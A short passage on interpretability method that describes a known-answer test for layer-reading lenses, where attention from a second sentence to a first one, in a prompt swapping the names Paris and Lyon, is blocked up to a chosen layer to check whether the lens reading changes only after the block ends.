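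Known-answer tests are harder to design because nobody can look up what a middle layer means, but the experimenter can control when a piece of information arrives. In the prompt where Paris and Lyon swap names, the experimenter can block every token of the second sentence from attending to the first sentence up to a chosen layer. Blocking only the last token would not be enough, because information about the swap could still reach it through earlier tokens in the second sentence. The prompt's first token can stay available because it comes before the names and so contains no information about them. Up to the chosen layer, the last token cannot have received the swap, so a faithful lens should not show its effect. If the model still answers "Lyon" at the end, the reading should change from "Paris" to "Lyon" somewhere after the block ends. Ending the block at different layers would show whether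 the change in the reading shifts accordingly.
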